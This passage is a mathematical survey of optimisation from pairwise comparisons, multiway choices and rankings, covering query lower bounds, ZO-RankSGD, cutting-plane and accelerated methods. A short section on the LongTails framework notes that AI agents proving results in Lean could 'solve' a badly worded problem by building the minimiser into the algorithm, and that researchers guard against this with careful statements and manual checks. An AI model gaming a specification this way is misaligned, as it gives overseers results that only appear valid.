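The published proof sketch spaces the candidates ε apart, but they should be 2√ε apart, because an error of ε in the value of f corresponds to a distance of √ε. It also gives an upper bound on the number of candidates where the proof needs a lower bound. Correcting both errors changes only the constant. In 2012, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht had stated a lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)) for single comparisons, but Saha and colleagues point out that the 2012 proof depends on noisy answers and doesn't cover exact ones.

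The opponent argument as given applies to learners who make no random choices, whereas both of the methods above draw random directions. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, had already dealt with this. They consider any method that learns about f only through questions with K possible answers, and require it to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The number of questions is then at least

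(log N + log(1 − δ)) / log K.

Allowing the learner to fail half the time lowers the bound by only one comparison, from 233 to 232.

Teytaud and Gelly studied evolution strategies, which create random variants of a point and keep the best, much like the design with m independent directions. They conclude that testing λ variants in parallel and learning only which is best speeds up the search by a factor at most logarithmic in λ.

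*Dueling Optimization with a Monotone Adversary* (Blum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a related bound, which Saha and colleagues credit as the inspiration for theirs. Under this bound, even a randomised learner needs Ω(d/log m) multiway queries on average to reach some fixed accuracy. Removing the dependence on d would require a list exponentially long in d. In 100 dimensions, the log₂ m of the multiway method reaches d only when m is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ points.

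Blum and colleagues arrived at the bound while studying a problem in which the judge may choose an option that wasn't offered. For example, a music service suggests two songs, and the listener searches for a third and plays that instead. The learner can assume only that the third song is at least as good as both suggestions. The choice may not reveal which suggestion was better, so methods that rely on comparing the two no longer work. Their method suggests the current point and a random point nearby, then moves to whatever point the judge returns. For strongly convex smooth functions with a fixed ratio L/μ, this takes O(d log²(1/ε)) rounds. The lower bound applies here too, because the judge may still choose only from the suggestions.

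### Reaching the bound on round bowls

For the round bowls in the proof, a learner can come within a small factor of the lower bound. Blum and colleagues describe a search that bisects one axis at a time and takes O(d log(1/ε)) comparisons. Comparing two points on the first axis shows which is closer to the first coordinate of x*, because the other coordinates of x* add the same amount to both values. Each comparison halves the interval that can contain that coordinate. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, seven halvings per coordinate are enough, for a total of 700 comparisons, compared with the lower bound of 233.

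A multiway query speeds this up. If the learner spaces 16 points evenly along the interval, the winner shows which sixteenth contains the coordinate. Two such queries per coordinate replace seven comparisons, so the total falls from 700 to 200. The speedup is 3.5 rather than log₂ 16 = 4 only because the second query is more precise than necessary.

This search relies on the bowl being perfectly round. If f has a long, slanting valley, the best position along one axis depends on the other coordinates, so finding each coordinate once is not enough.

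### What "optimal" means for these rates

Saha and colleagues describe their rates as optimal in m, and for strongly convex functions this claim is well founded. The restarts of section 2 also work with multiway queries, for a total of O(d(L/μ) log A/log m). For a fixed ratio L/μ, this matches the lower bound's dependence on d, the accuracy and m. In the earlier example with d = 100, L/μ = 10 and A = 2,000,000, restarts needed about 63,000 steps with single comparisons, and they need about 16,000 with lists of 16.

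Without strong convexity, the method takes O(dA/log m) queries. The lower bound still applies, because the round bowls are also smooth and convex. Both bounds contain the factor 1/log m, but the upper bound grows linearly with A and the lower bound only logarithmically. In the running example with m = 16, the upper bound is 4,000 queries and the lower bound is 59.

This gap also weakens the claim about m. For functions that are smooth but not strongly convex, the counting argument does not rule out a multiway method that beats the best pairwise method by more than a factor of log m. It is certain only that the factor is at most m − 1, because m − 1 pairwise comparisons are always enough to find the best of m points. Saha and colleagues leave open whether a lower bound proportional to d/ε holds for these functions, a question discussed in section 5.

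The results above also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Under Plackett–Luce noise, a standard model of random choice (section 6), longer lists may bring no gain.

### The experiments

Saha and colleagues tested the three methods on artificial functions in 32 dimensions, starting with every coordinate at 0.5. They used m = 6 for both the batched and the multiway method. Since log₂ 6 rounds down to 2, the multiway method as they define it uses only four of the six points it is allowed. In each round, the batched method gets six signs, the multiway method two, and the single-comparison method one. By the rough count above, the batched method should be about 5.5 times as fast as single comparisons, and the multiway method about twice as fast.

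The first test function was ‖x‖², which satisfies all the assumptions. The second, 3 plus the sum of the sines of the coordinates, has a minimum of −29. It is not convex, and it curves downwards in every direction at the starting point, so none of the theorems cover it. On both functions, the batched method was fastest, the multiway method came second and single comparisons were slowest.

Saha and colleagues also tested different values of m on the function ‖x‖² + ½‖x‖₁², where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. It is strongly convex but not L-smooth, because it has kinks wherever a coordinate is zero. They report that the time to converge fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for batched queries and to 1/log m for multiway queries, as the theorems predict for smooth functions.

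The ranking of the three methods depends on measuring effort in queries. A batched query with m = 6 shows the judge 12 points, the multiway query shows four, and a single comparison shows two. All three show two points per sign, so the theory would predict nearly a three-way tie if the experiment had counted points instead of queries.

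## Does a full ranking tell more than the winner alone?

A query with N possible answers gives at most log₂ N bits of information, and only if all the answers are equally likely. With eight points, a comparison between two of them gives at most 1 bit, and choosing the best of all eight gives at most 3. A full ranking gives up to 15.3 bits, because eight points have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Naming the best two in order gives up to 5.8 bits, and naming the best four in order gives up to 10.7.

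The information gap between a full ranking and the winner alone widens as the list gets longer. The winner of m points gives log₂ m bits, while a full ranking gives log₂(m!) bits, which grows faster than m. The counting argument of section 3 therefore allows a full ranking to reduce the number of queries by far more than a factor of log m. The actual gain depends on which rankings can occur and on how the learner turns a ranking into a step.

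### How many rankings are possible

Suppose an art judge ranks paintings by a weighted average of d numerical attributes. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings that such a judge can produce by changing the weights. The same count applies to a ranking query about points close to w, where f is almost linear, with the points' coordinates as the attributes and the gradient as the weights.

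For any two points, the gradients that would make them tie form a hyperplane through the origin. Together, these hyperplanes cut the space of gradients into wedge-shaped regions, one for each possible ranking. The learner can therefore tell from a ranking which region contains the gradient.

Let Q(m, d) be the number of regions for m points in d dimensions. A further point adds m hyperplanes, one for its tie with each old point. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into Q(m, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The new hyperplanes create no extra regions where they cross each other. At such a crossing the new point ties with two old points, so those two also tie with each other, and the crossing lies on an old boundary. This gives

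Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m Q(m, d − 1).

Points on a line have only two rankings, forwards and backwards, so Q(m, 1) = 2. In the plane, three points have all 6 rankings, and four points have 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 of the 24. The number doesn't depend on where the points are, as long as they avoid special positions such as three on a line. But their positions affect which rankings are possible. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it can't come first or last.

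Smith (2014) tabulates these counts. For eight points they are as follows.

| Dimensions | Possible rankings | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 646 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 3,976 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 14,184 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 30,240 | 14.9 |
| 7 or more | 40,320 | 15.3 |

Every ranking of m points is possible when the dimension d is at least m − 1. In 100 dimensions, some rankings are therefore impossible only when the list has more than 101 points. For much longer lists, the number of possible rankings, Q(m, d), grows like m^(2(d − 1)), so the information in a ranking grows only logarithmically with m, as it does for the winner.

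The points that work best for a multiway query can work poorly for a ranking. For example, the eight corners of the box from section 3 can be ranked in only 96 ways, so a ranking gives at most 6.6 bits. It shows the signs of the three slopes, their order by size, and whether the steepest is larger than the other two combined.

### The best of m random steps

Rechenberg described evolution strategies like those in section 3, which move to the best of several random variants, in a 1973 book. Jaegerskuepper explains in a dissertation on these strategies that they imitate mutation by adding a random vector to the current candidate, in the simplest case with every direction equally likely. Some strategies keep the old candidate if no variant beats it. Teytaud and Fournier (2008) point out in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* that most evolution strategies use only comparisons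 of function values, so they are comparison-based optimisers.

Suppose the random vectors are Gaussian, with each of their d coordinates drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, so each vector's downhill component is also a draw from that distribution. At a small scale, the winner is the vector with the largest downhill component.

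A draw exceeds a large number t with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among m draws, about one exceeds t when m e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives

t = √(2 ln m).

The largest of m standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln m) on average. For any s > 0, the exponential of s times the largest draw is at most the sum of the m exponentials e^(saᵢ), where aᵢ is the i-th draw. Each of these exponentials has an average of e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest draw is at most (ln m)/s + s/2 on average, which equals √(2 ln m) when s = √(2 ln m). The true averages are somewhat lower: 1.54 for m = 10, 2.51 for m = 100 and 3.24 for m = 1,000, compared with bounds of 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72.

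The progress calculation of section 2 turns this into a number of queries:

queries ≈ (A/2) × (average squared length of the step) / (average downhill part)².

Choosing the winner doesn't affect its sideways coordinates, so the squared length of the step stays close to d. The square of the downhill part is close to 2 ln m for long lists. The number of queries is therefore roughly proportional to d/ln m, which is the logarithmic gain of section 3. Going from 10 variants to 100 reduces the number of steps by a factor of only about 2.7.

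### From a ranking to a step

Moving to the winner ignores the order of the other points. Tang and colleagues designed a method, ZO-RankSGD, that uses the whole answer to a ranking query. From the current point w, the learner

1. draws m Gaussian vectors ξ₁, …, ξ_m and shows the points w + γξᵢ;
2. receives the best k of them in order;
3. draws an arrow from point i to point j whenever the answer implies that i is better than j;
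4. averages the differences ξᵢ − ξⱼ over all the arrows and moves η times this average.

Suppose m = 5, k = 3, and the judge answers "x₁, then x₃, then x₂". Then x₁ beats the other four points, x₃ beats x₂, x₄ and x₅, and x₂ beats x₄ and x₅, which makes nine arrows. The only pair without an arrow is x₄ and x₅, which the judge left unranked. In general there are km − k(k + 1)/2 arrows.

An implementation doesn't need to build this graph, because each vector's weight in the sum is the number of points it beats minus the number that beat it. In the example, the weights are 4 for ξ₁, 2 for ξ₃, 0 for ξ₂, and −3 for both ξ₄ and ξ₅, and the learner divides the weighted sum by nine. The third-placed point drops out because it beats two points and loses to two. With k = 1, the step goes from the average of the losers towards the winner.

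### What the lower places add

Tang and colleagues use the variance of this average to explain why a ranking helps. The expected squared length of the average is at most the sum of three terms, which come from multiplying together the differences between the arrows.

An arrow multiplied by itself contributes about 2d, the average squared length of the difference between two Gaussian vectors. After averaging, these contributions are of order d/(km). Arrows that share a point are correlated, and their products add a term of order d/k, which vanishes as k grows but not as m grows alone. Arrows with no point in common contribute a term that never vanishes. Tang and colleagues bound this last term by 32/π, or about 10, for quadratic functions that curve equally in every direction. For other functions they prove only that it is at most 2d, which is too weak to show that a longer ranking helps.

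Judging by the term of order d/k, ranking ten points seems much better than picking the best of 100. The term's coefficient is 0.36 for ranking ten and 0.99 for picking the best of 100, where all 99 arrows start at the winner.

But the difference is smaller than this suggests. Tang and colleagues say that a ranking gives the same average step as a single comparison and only reduces the variance, which is correct for full rankings, since they include every pair. When k is smaller than m, however, every arrow starts at one of the best k points, and these lie further downhill than a randomly chosen point. This makes the average downhill part longer, which partly makes up for the larger variance.

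The table shows both effects for the running example (d = 100, A = 200), using the formula above with γ small enough for f to look linear. It leaves out the queries used to track the best point so far.

| Query | Downhill part | Sideways part | Queries | Points shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 1.13 | 14.1 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| Best of 10 | 1.71 | 10.5 | 3,870 | 38,700 |
| Best of 100 | 2.53 | 10.0 | 1,660 | 166,000 |
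| Full ranking of 10 | 1.13 | 4.0 | 1,370 | 13,700 |
| Full ranking of 100 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 206 | 20,600 |

A longer list helps the winner-only method mainly by lengthening the downhill part, and the full-ranking method mainly by shrinking the sideways part. Fully ranking ten options is still better than choosing the best of 100, but only by about a sixth. With full rankings, doubling m nearly halves the number of queries while m is well below d. As m grows further, the number of queries levels off towards A/2 = 100, as it does for large batches.

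Unlike longer winner-only lists, full rankings also reduce the number of points that the learner has to show, but they take more work from the judge. Sorting ten points takes at least log₂(10!), or about 21.8, yes-or-no comparisons on average. The 1,370 rankings therefore take about 30,000 comparisons, nearly twice the 15,700 needed when each query is a single comparison. Rankings are a good choice when most of the effort goes into producing the options, for example if each one is a robot's attempt at a task, but not when most of it goes into comparing them.

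### A guarantee without convexity

The bounds so far apply to convex functions. Tang and colleagues assume only that f is twice differentiable, L-smooth and bounded below. The learner may then get stuck in a local minimum, so they bound the length of the gradient instead of the gap to the global minimum.

They first show that the average step has a downhill part of at least 1, apart from an error that shrinks with γ. A step therefore lowers f on average by at least

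η‖∇f(w)‖ − ηCγL − (η²L/2)V,

where C depends only on d, and V is the bound on the average squared length from the three terms above. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed the starting gap f(x₀) − f*, where f* is a lower bound on f. Adding up the steps and dividing by ηT gives

smallest gradient length ≤ (f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) + CγL + (ηL/2)V,

on average. Choosing η = 1/√(dT) and γ = √(d/T)/C makes all three terms of order √(d/T), because V is at most a constant times d. Reaching a point with half the gradient length thus takes four times as many queries.

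The numbers m and k affect this rate only through V, so the theorem guarantees a faster search from longer rankings only to the extent that they are known to reduce V.

The bound also concerns the smallest gradient among the points visited, and the learner cannot tell which point has it because comparisons do not reveal gradient lengths. A small gradient does not guarantee a low value either, since the point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

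In practice, a learner also needs to choose η. Tang and colleagues add a multiway query after each direction estimate, in which the judge picks the best of the current point and several steps of different lengths. If the current point wins, the learner knows that none of the steps helped. A smaller distance γ gives more accurate directions in theory, but when the judge is a person, the options must differ enough for them to see which is better.

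### Tests on functions, robots and images

Tang and colleagues first tested ZO-RankSGD in 100 dimensions on ‖x‖² and on the Rosenbrock function, which is not convex and has a long, curved valley. Each method used 15 queries per step. Methods that estimate a direction used five of these to choose the step length. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately and averaged the results over ten runs.

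With full rankings, ZO-RankSGD performed better than three other methods that don't use function values: SCOBO, the pairwise method for sparse gradients from section 2; GLD-Fast, which moves to the best point it has tried; and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random perturbations. ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as ZO-SGD, which uses the exact values.

The rough count helps to explain this last result. In the running example, the learner needs about 1,200 queries if it weights ten perturbations by their exact values, and 1,370 if it uses their ranks and takes steps of comparable length. For longer lists whose length is still well below d, ranks are about 95% as efficient as values. Most of the useful information in the values is in their order, at least where f is nearly linear.

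In a second test on the same two functions, the researchers varied m and k. As they had predicted, fully ranking ten points worked better than picking only the best of 100. The table above leads to the same prediction, but with a much smaller margin than the variance term of order d/k suggests.

Next, they trained controllers for three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The learner ran five versions of a controller and received their ranking by total reward. ZO-RankSGD clearly outperformed CMA-ES, which used the same kind of ranking, on all three tasks. It also matched ZO-SGD, which used the five reward values. The rankings came from the simulator's rewards, so this experiment does not show how well the method works with human rankings.

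The last experiment did use people. Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from text, starts from an array of random numbers, and different starting numbers give different images for the same text. The researchers left the model unchanged and generated images with no further randomness, so for a given text the image depended only on the starting numbers. Small changes to these numbers usually produced similar images, which gave the learner a reasonably continuous function to optimise.

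The search began from the best of several random images. In each round, the researchers ranked a set of variants themselves, and the learner updated the starting numbers. Published examples include a person with more accurate fingers and eyes, and an image that gained the orange juice specified in its text prompt. For comparison, the researchers ran the same method using rankings from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Some of the resulting images looked worse than the starting images.

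These images show that the method can work with a human judge, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. The researchers judged the images during the search and also chose which examples to present. A comparison by people who don't know which method made each image would be stronger evidence.

### Earlier bounds from evolution strategies

Long before these experiments, researchers on evolution strategies had asked whether full rankings help. Teytaud and Gelly, whose 2006 counting bound appeared in section 3, also showed that rankings can achieve something that selection cannot. Selection here means naming a set of good points without ordering them. A list of m points has 2^m subsets, so selection can reduce the volume that may contain the minimiser by a factor of at most 2 per point.

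Their ranking method searches a triangle, or the equivalent shape with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. They divide the triangle into six pieces, according to which corner is nearest, second nearest and furthest. On functions they construct for the purpose, the ranking of the three corners shows which piece contains the minimiser, and the search continues inside that piece. Three evaluations cut the area by a factor of 6. In 100 dimensions, 101 evaluations cut the volume by a factor of 101!, or about 38 per evaluation. As with the full rankings in the table, the method evaluates fewer points but needs no fewer comparisons, because sorting the corners takes many.

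Teytaud and Fournier found that this advantage is limited on the round bowls f(x) = ‖x − x*‖². Two points tie when the minimiser x* lies on the hyperplane halfway between them. A list of m points has fewer than m² such hyperplanes, which cut the space into at most m^(2d) regions. The ranking is the same for every x* within a region, so it gives at most 2d log₂ m bits. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this is about 2,700 bits, compared with 118,000 if every order were possible. For lists much longer than d, the speedup from full rankings is therefore at most logarithmic in m.

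Ranking points by distance can still produce more outcomes than Cover's count for linear functions. Smith imagines the points as election candidates and x* as a voter who prefers nearer candidates. Eight points in the plane allow 351 rankings by distance but only 56 by a linear function. A learner that spreads its points far enough apart for the curvature of f to matter can therefore learn about the position of the minimiser as well as the direction of the gradient.

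For shorter lists, Teytaud and Fournier show that the speedup can be proportional to m. Their method puts two points on each axis, one on either side of the current point, and asks for a ranking of all 2d. The ranking shows which half of each axis contains the minimiser, so one query halves all d intervals. The search that took 700 comparisons in section 3 takes seven rankings of 200 points. But the learner uses only d pairs from each ranking, so d comparisons asked in one batch would work just as well.

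Teytaud and Fournier also study other families of functions, using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of sets is. Here the sets are the regions where a function lies below some threshold. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest group of points from which these regions can pick out every possible subset. V is d + 1 for round bowls and at most d + d(d + 1)/2 for elliptical ones.

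If the judge names the best few of m points without ordering them, there are at most m^V possible answers, so the speedup is at most logarithmic in m for long lists. A full ranking has at most 2^(4Vm) outcomes, so the bound allows a speedup proportional to m. Teytaud and Fournier leave open for which functions the full ranking is worth keeping. The table above gives a partial answer for smooth convex functions, where the gain is close to proportional to m while m is well below d.

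Fournier and Teytaud published a journal version, *Lower Bounds for Comparison Based Evolution Strategies Using VC-dimension and Sign Patterns* (2011). According to the abstract of a later chapter, *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies*, researchers have since used the bounds to design faster parallel algorithms.

This history narrows two later claims of priority. Saha and colleagues say they were the first to study convex optimisation with multiway preferences. Their lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)/log m) follows from Teytaud and Gelly's theorem when the number of possible answers is m. Their main addition is a method with a guarantee for every smooth convex function, whereas the two evolution-strategy papers from 2006 and 2008 prove how fast particular methods converge only on narrower families, such as functions shaped like round bowls.

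Tang and colleagues call ZO-RankSGD the first rank-based zeroth-order algorithm with a theoretical guarantee. That claim is too broad, because Teytaud and Fournier had already proved how fast their own full-ranking method converges on round, bowl-shaped functions. ZO-RankSGD's guarantee does go well beyond that result, since it covers smooth non-convex functions.

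## How few comparisons are enough for a smooth convex function?

For smooth convex functions that are not strongly convex, the number of queries that the methods in sections 2 and 3 need grows in proportion to A, but the lower bound grows only like log A. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers closed most of this gap, mainly by finding faster methods.

### Cutting away part of the space

*Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions* (Zhang and Li, 2024) gives two methods for this class. Both use the routine in section 2 to estimate the whole direction of the gradient. The first, normalised descent, moves along the estimated direction and needs Õ(dA) comparisons, the same rate as random steps apart from logarithmic factors. The second, a cutting-plane method, needs Õ(d²) comparisons.

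A cutting-plane method keeps a region that contains the good points and shrinks it. Suppose the learner estimates the normalised gradient n at a point c. By convexity, any point y that has a lower function value than c must satisfy ⟨n, y − c⟩ < 0, so the learner can discard the points that don't. This test uses only the gradient's direction, so the learner doesn't need to know its length.

Richtárik and Mahran work out a version that starts with the ball of radius 2R around the starting point and repeatedly cuts through the centroid (centre of mass) of the remaining region. A cut through the centroid of a convex region removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%, whatever the angle of the cut. Every point within √(ε/L) of the minimiser is better than ε-optimal, and no cut removes any of this small ball until some centroid is ε-optimal. The starting ball has (2√A)^d times the volume of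 the small one, so O(d log A) cuts are enough. Each cut takes O(d log(dA)) comparisons, so the total is O(d² log A log(dA)).

In the running example (d = 100, A = 200), cutting planes with the paper's settings take 910 cuts of 2,279 comparisons each, or 2.1 million comparisons, while random steps take 31,400. But the cutting-plane count depends on A only through logarithms. With A = 2,000,000, cutting planes take 7.7 million comparisons and random steps take 314 million. The cutting-plane count excludes the work of computing centroids, which is heavy in high dimensions.

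### Acceleration under strong convexity

A learner who sees gradients can avoid the factor A in another way. Ordinary gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to A. In 1983 Nesterov reduced this to √A by combining each new gradient with information from earlier ones, a technique called acceleration. A learner who sees exact values can imitate this using O(d√A) of them, because the values at the current point and at one nearby point per axis approximate the gradient well.

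Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov (2024), in *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values*, achieved acceleration with comparisons for strongly convex functions. Their method moves along one randomly chosen coordinate axis at a time. An ordinary coordinate method uses the slope along the axis to decide how far to go, but theirs uses a golden-section search. The learner compares two points inside an interval and discards the end beyond the worse one. The spacing of the points lets the learner reuse one of them, so each further comparison shrinks the interval to 62% of its length. The search ends near the lowest point on the axis.

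Accelerated methods keep two points, and the second takes longer steps to carry the momentum. The line search often moves the first point further than the standard step would, and scaling up that move for the second point could make the step worse. Lobanov and colleagues therefore run a separate line search for the second point. Their method needs Õ(d√(L/μ)) comparisons, whereas the restarts of section 2 need O(d(L/μ) log A). When L/μ = 100, the factor that depends on this ratio falls from 100 to 10.

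Richtárik and Mahran point out that the proof assumes exact line searches. In a numerical experiment on a quadratic function, the accelerated method overtook gradient descent and a coordinate method, both of which had access to gradients. However, the experiment used one line search per step, and the theorem covers the version with two.

### Why the general case looked harder

Without strong convexity, two standard methods of acceleration seemed unusable. One is Nesterov's method, which takes steps proportional to the length of the gradient, and comparisons don't reveal that length.

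The other route is to add a quadratic term, (μ/2)‖x − x₀‖², to f, where x₀ is the starting point, so that the sum is strongly convex. If μ is a small multiple of ε/R², this term adds less than ε at the minimiser of f, so a point that nearly minimises the sum also nearly minimises f. The ratio L/μ is then of order A, and the method for strongly convex functions would take Õ(d√A) comparisons.

But these comparisons would have to be of the sum, and the judge compares only values of f. Take x₀ = 0 on a line, with the bowl x²/2, and suppose f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 2. The sums at 1 and 2 are 3.5 and 4, so 1 is better. If we replace f with 5f, the sums are 15.5 and 12, so 2 is better. The judge prefers 2 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from its answer which sum is lower.

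Zhang and Li left open whether a comparison method could be built on accelerated gradient methods. Richtárik and Mahran answered this question in November 2026 with a method that uses only the direction of the gradient.

### A ray, a plane and a memory

Their starting point is a family of methods that Nemirovski introduced in 1982, which search a small subspace for its lowest point at every step. In the exact version, the learner sees the normalised gradient and can find the lowest point on a line or plane exactly. It also keeps a memory vector q, which starts at zero. From the current point x, the learner

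1. finds the normalised gradient n at x and adds it to q;
2. searches the ray from x in the direction −n for its lowest point, p;
3. searches the plane of all points x₀ + a(p − x₀) + bq, for any numbers a and b, and moves to its lowest point.

Earlier methods of this kind add up the gradients, sometimes with weights, so the sum depends on the gradients' lengths. This method adds a vector of length 1 for each gradient, so rescaling f does not change the learner's path.

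For the function x₁² + 2x₂² of section 2, starting at (2.5, −3), the first ray search reaches about (1.15, 0.24), lowering f from 24.25 to 1.44. The plane search adds nothing yet, because p − x₀ and q lie along the same line. In the second step, the plane is the whole two-dimensional space, so the learner reaches the minimum. In 100 dimensions, a plane covers only a small part of the space, so the proof has to show that searching a good sequence of planes is enough.

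### Why K steps bring the gap down to 2LR²/K²

Let x_t be the point after t steps, n_t the normalised gradient there, G_t the gradient's length and Δ_t the gap f(x_t) − f(x*). The memory after t steps is q_t = n₀ + … + n_{t−1}. The learner has no access to G_t or Δ_t, which appear only in the proof. If either is zero, x_t is a minimiser, so suppose both stay positive.

The ray in step 2 includes the ordinary gradient step, x_t − ∇f(x_t)/L. By smoothness, that step lowers f by at least G_t²/(2L). The lowest point on the ray is at least as good, and the plane contains that point, so

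Δ_t − Δ_{t+1} ≥ G_t²/(2L).

Since x_t is the lowest point on its plane, f is level at x_t in every direction within the plane. The gradient there is therefore perpendicular to the plane, and in particular to q_t and to x_t − x₀. (For t = 0, both vectors are zero.)

Because each new n_t is perpendicular to the memory q_t, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖q_{t+1}‖² = ‖q_t‖² + 1. After K steps the memory has length √K.

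Convexity gives Δ_t ≤ G_t⟨n_t, x_t − x*⟩. The part of x_t − x* that leads from x₀ to x_t is perpendicular to n_t, so x₀ can replace x_t on the right-hand side. Dividing by G_t and adding up all K steps gives

Δ₀/G₀ + … + Δ_{K−1}/G_{K−1} ≤ ⟨q_K, x₀ − x*⟩ ≤ R√K.

The plane search prevents the gradients from all pointing the same way. If they did, the memory would have length K and the limit would be RK.

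The same sum also has a lower limit. Let r_t = (Δ_t − Δ_{t+1})/Δ_t². The first inequality says that G_t is at most √(2L(Δ_t − Δ_{t+1})), so Δ_t/G_t is at least 1/√(2Lr_t). The gaps never increase, which means that r_t is at most 1/Δ_{t+1} − 1/Δ_t. Adding up these differences cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the r_t sum to at most 1/Δ_K. For a given total, the sum of the terms 1/√r_t is smallest when all the r_t are equal. Each is then at most 1/(KΔ_K), and

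Δ₀/G₀ + … + Δ_{K−1}/G_{K−1} ≥ K√(KΔ_K)/√(2L).

Putting the two limits together gives K√(KΔ_K) ≤ R√(2LK), which simplifies to

Δ_K ≤ 2LR²/K².

The learner therefore reaches an ε-optimal point after √(2A) steps, rounded up. In the running example that is 20 steps, compared with a bound of 100 for unaccelerated descent with perfect directions.

The proof assumes that the function reaches a minimum on both the ray and the plane. Richtárik and Mahran construct a smooth convex function that keeps decreasing along the first ray without reaching a minimum. This cannot happen if the function has a bounded set of minimisers.

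### Replacing the exact steps with comparisons

Estimating the direction with the routine from section 2 takes O(d log(dK)) comparisons. To search along the ray, the learner compares two neighbouring points in the middle of a segment. The answer shows in which direction f decreases, so the learner keeps the half on that side and repeats. The whole search takes O(log K) comparisons.

The plane search is a cutting-plane method in two dimensions. The learner keeps an ellipse, estimates the direction of the gradient at its centre and discards the half where f cannot be lower than at the centre. It then encloses the remaining half in a new ellipse with about 77% of the old area. The search takes O(log² K) comparisons.

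After each search, the learner compares the result with the point where the search started and keeps the better one, so a poor estimate can waste a step but never raise f.

The learner must also limit both searches to a finite area. The function's lowest point on a disc may lie on the rim, where the gradient may not be perpendicular to the plane. This effect shrinks as the disc grows relative to R, so Richtárik and Mahran use discs with a radius of more than 16KR, even though a minimiser lies within R of the starting point.

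With all the errors included, the guarantee weakens from 2LR²/K² to 36LR²/K². They set K to 10√A, rounded up, which is enough. The total is

O(√A [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]),

or Õ(d√A) comparisons. As with random steps, the learner needs L, R and ε in advance and cannot tell when to stop early.

### The same rate from AI agents

Also in November 2026, an automated system reached the same rate. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which AI agents, running on Codex and Claude Code, look for methods with better query bounds. A researcher specifies the class of functions, what the method may observe and how accurate its answer must be. The agents then propose a method, a bound on its queries and a proof, which the proof checker Lean 4 verifies.

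Lean can only check the statement it receives, so the wording matters. The statement requires a single algorithm that is fixed before the function is chosen and receives only the permitted information. Otherwise an agent could "solve" a problem by building the minimiser into the algorithm. The researchers also check by hand that each formal problem matches the intended one. They report more than 100 new results in optimisation.

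Richtárik and Mahran describe the system's method for smooth convex functions. It estimates a direction as Zhang and Li do, then searches a three-dimensional box around the starting point. The sides of the box follow the displacement from the starting point to the current point, the new direction and the sum of the earlier directions. The method combines the ingredients of the ray and plane method into one search. With ℓ = 1 + log(d(1 + A)), the bound is O((1 + √A)(dℓ + ℓ³)). This bound differs in order from the other bound only when d is smaller than about ℓ². The ray and plane method also had help from AI, as its paper acknowledges.

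The agents also improved a comparison bound for non-convex functions. For smooth functions in general, Zhang and Li's method takes Õ(d/ε²) comparisons to find a point where the gradient's length is at most ε. If the function's curvature also changes smoothly, the new method visits such a point within Õ(d/ε^(7/4)) comparisons. An earlier method for this case scales better with the accuracy, as 1/ε^(3/2), but worse with the dimension, as d².

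### A matching lower bound

No comparison method can improve on Õ(d√A) by more than logarithmic factors while A is between 32 and d². The proof rests on a result about exact values. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, show that for A ≥ 32 a learner needs at least

(d/4096) · min{d, √A}

function values. The bound holds even if the learner makes random choices, evaluates f anywhere with unlimited precision and succeeds only two times out of three.

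The hard functions are quadratic bowls stretched by different amounts in unknown directions. A d × d matrix describes the stretching, and each function value gives the learner one linear equation about its entries. Dorn and colleagues choose the matrix at random and show that too few equations leave the position of the minimum too uncertain. The cap is at d² because a quadratic function in d dimensions has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, so that many values determine it completely and let the learner calculate the minimum.

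To apply this to comparisons, Richtárik and Mahran note that a learner with exact values can answer any comparison by evaluating f at both points. A method that makes T comparisons thus becomes a method that uses at most 2T values, so comparison methods need at least half as many queries as the bound above. For A up to d² the accelerated method matches this apart from logarithms, and for larger A the cutting-plane method does. The query complexity for A ≥ 32 is therefore

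Θ̃(d · min{d, √A}),

where Θ̃ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The two comparison methods can also run on exact values, using at most twice as many queries, so the complexity with exact values has the same form. Seeing the values instead of only their order therefore saves at most constant and logarithmic factors.

The constant 1/4096 makes the lower bound weak for any particular problem. For d = 1,000 and A = 10⁴, the halved formula gives a minimum of only 13 comparisons, while the counting argument of section 3 gives a minimum of 5,144. The new bound is valuable for showing how the number of comparisons needed grows.

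### Three methods at d = 1,000 and A = 10⁴

The table compares the methods first by their rates alone and then with constants and logarithms included. In the last column, the entry for random steps uses the calculation from section 2 and includes the comparison that keeps track of the best point. The entries for the other two methods use Richtárik and Mahran's settings.

| Method | Rate | Rate alone | With constants and logarithms |
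|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised descent (random steps) | dA | 10,000,000 | 16 million |
| Cutting planes | d² | 1,000,000 | 432 million |
| Accelerated | d√A | 100,000 | up to 199 million |

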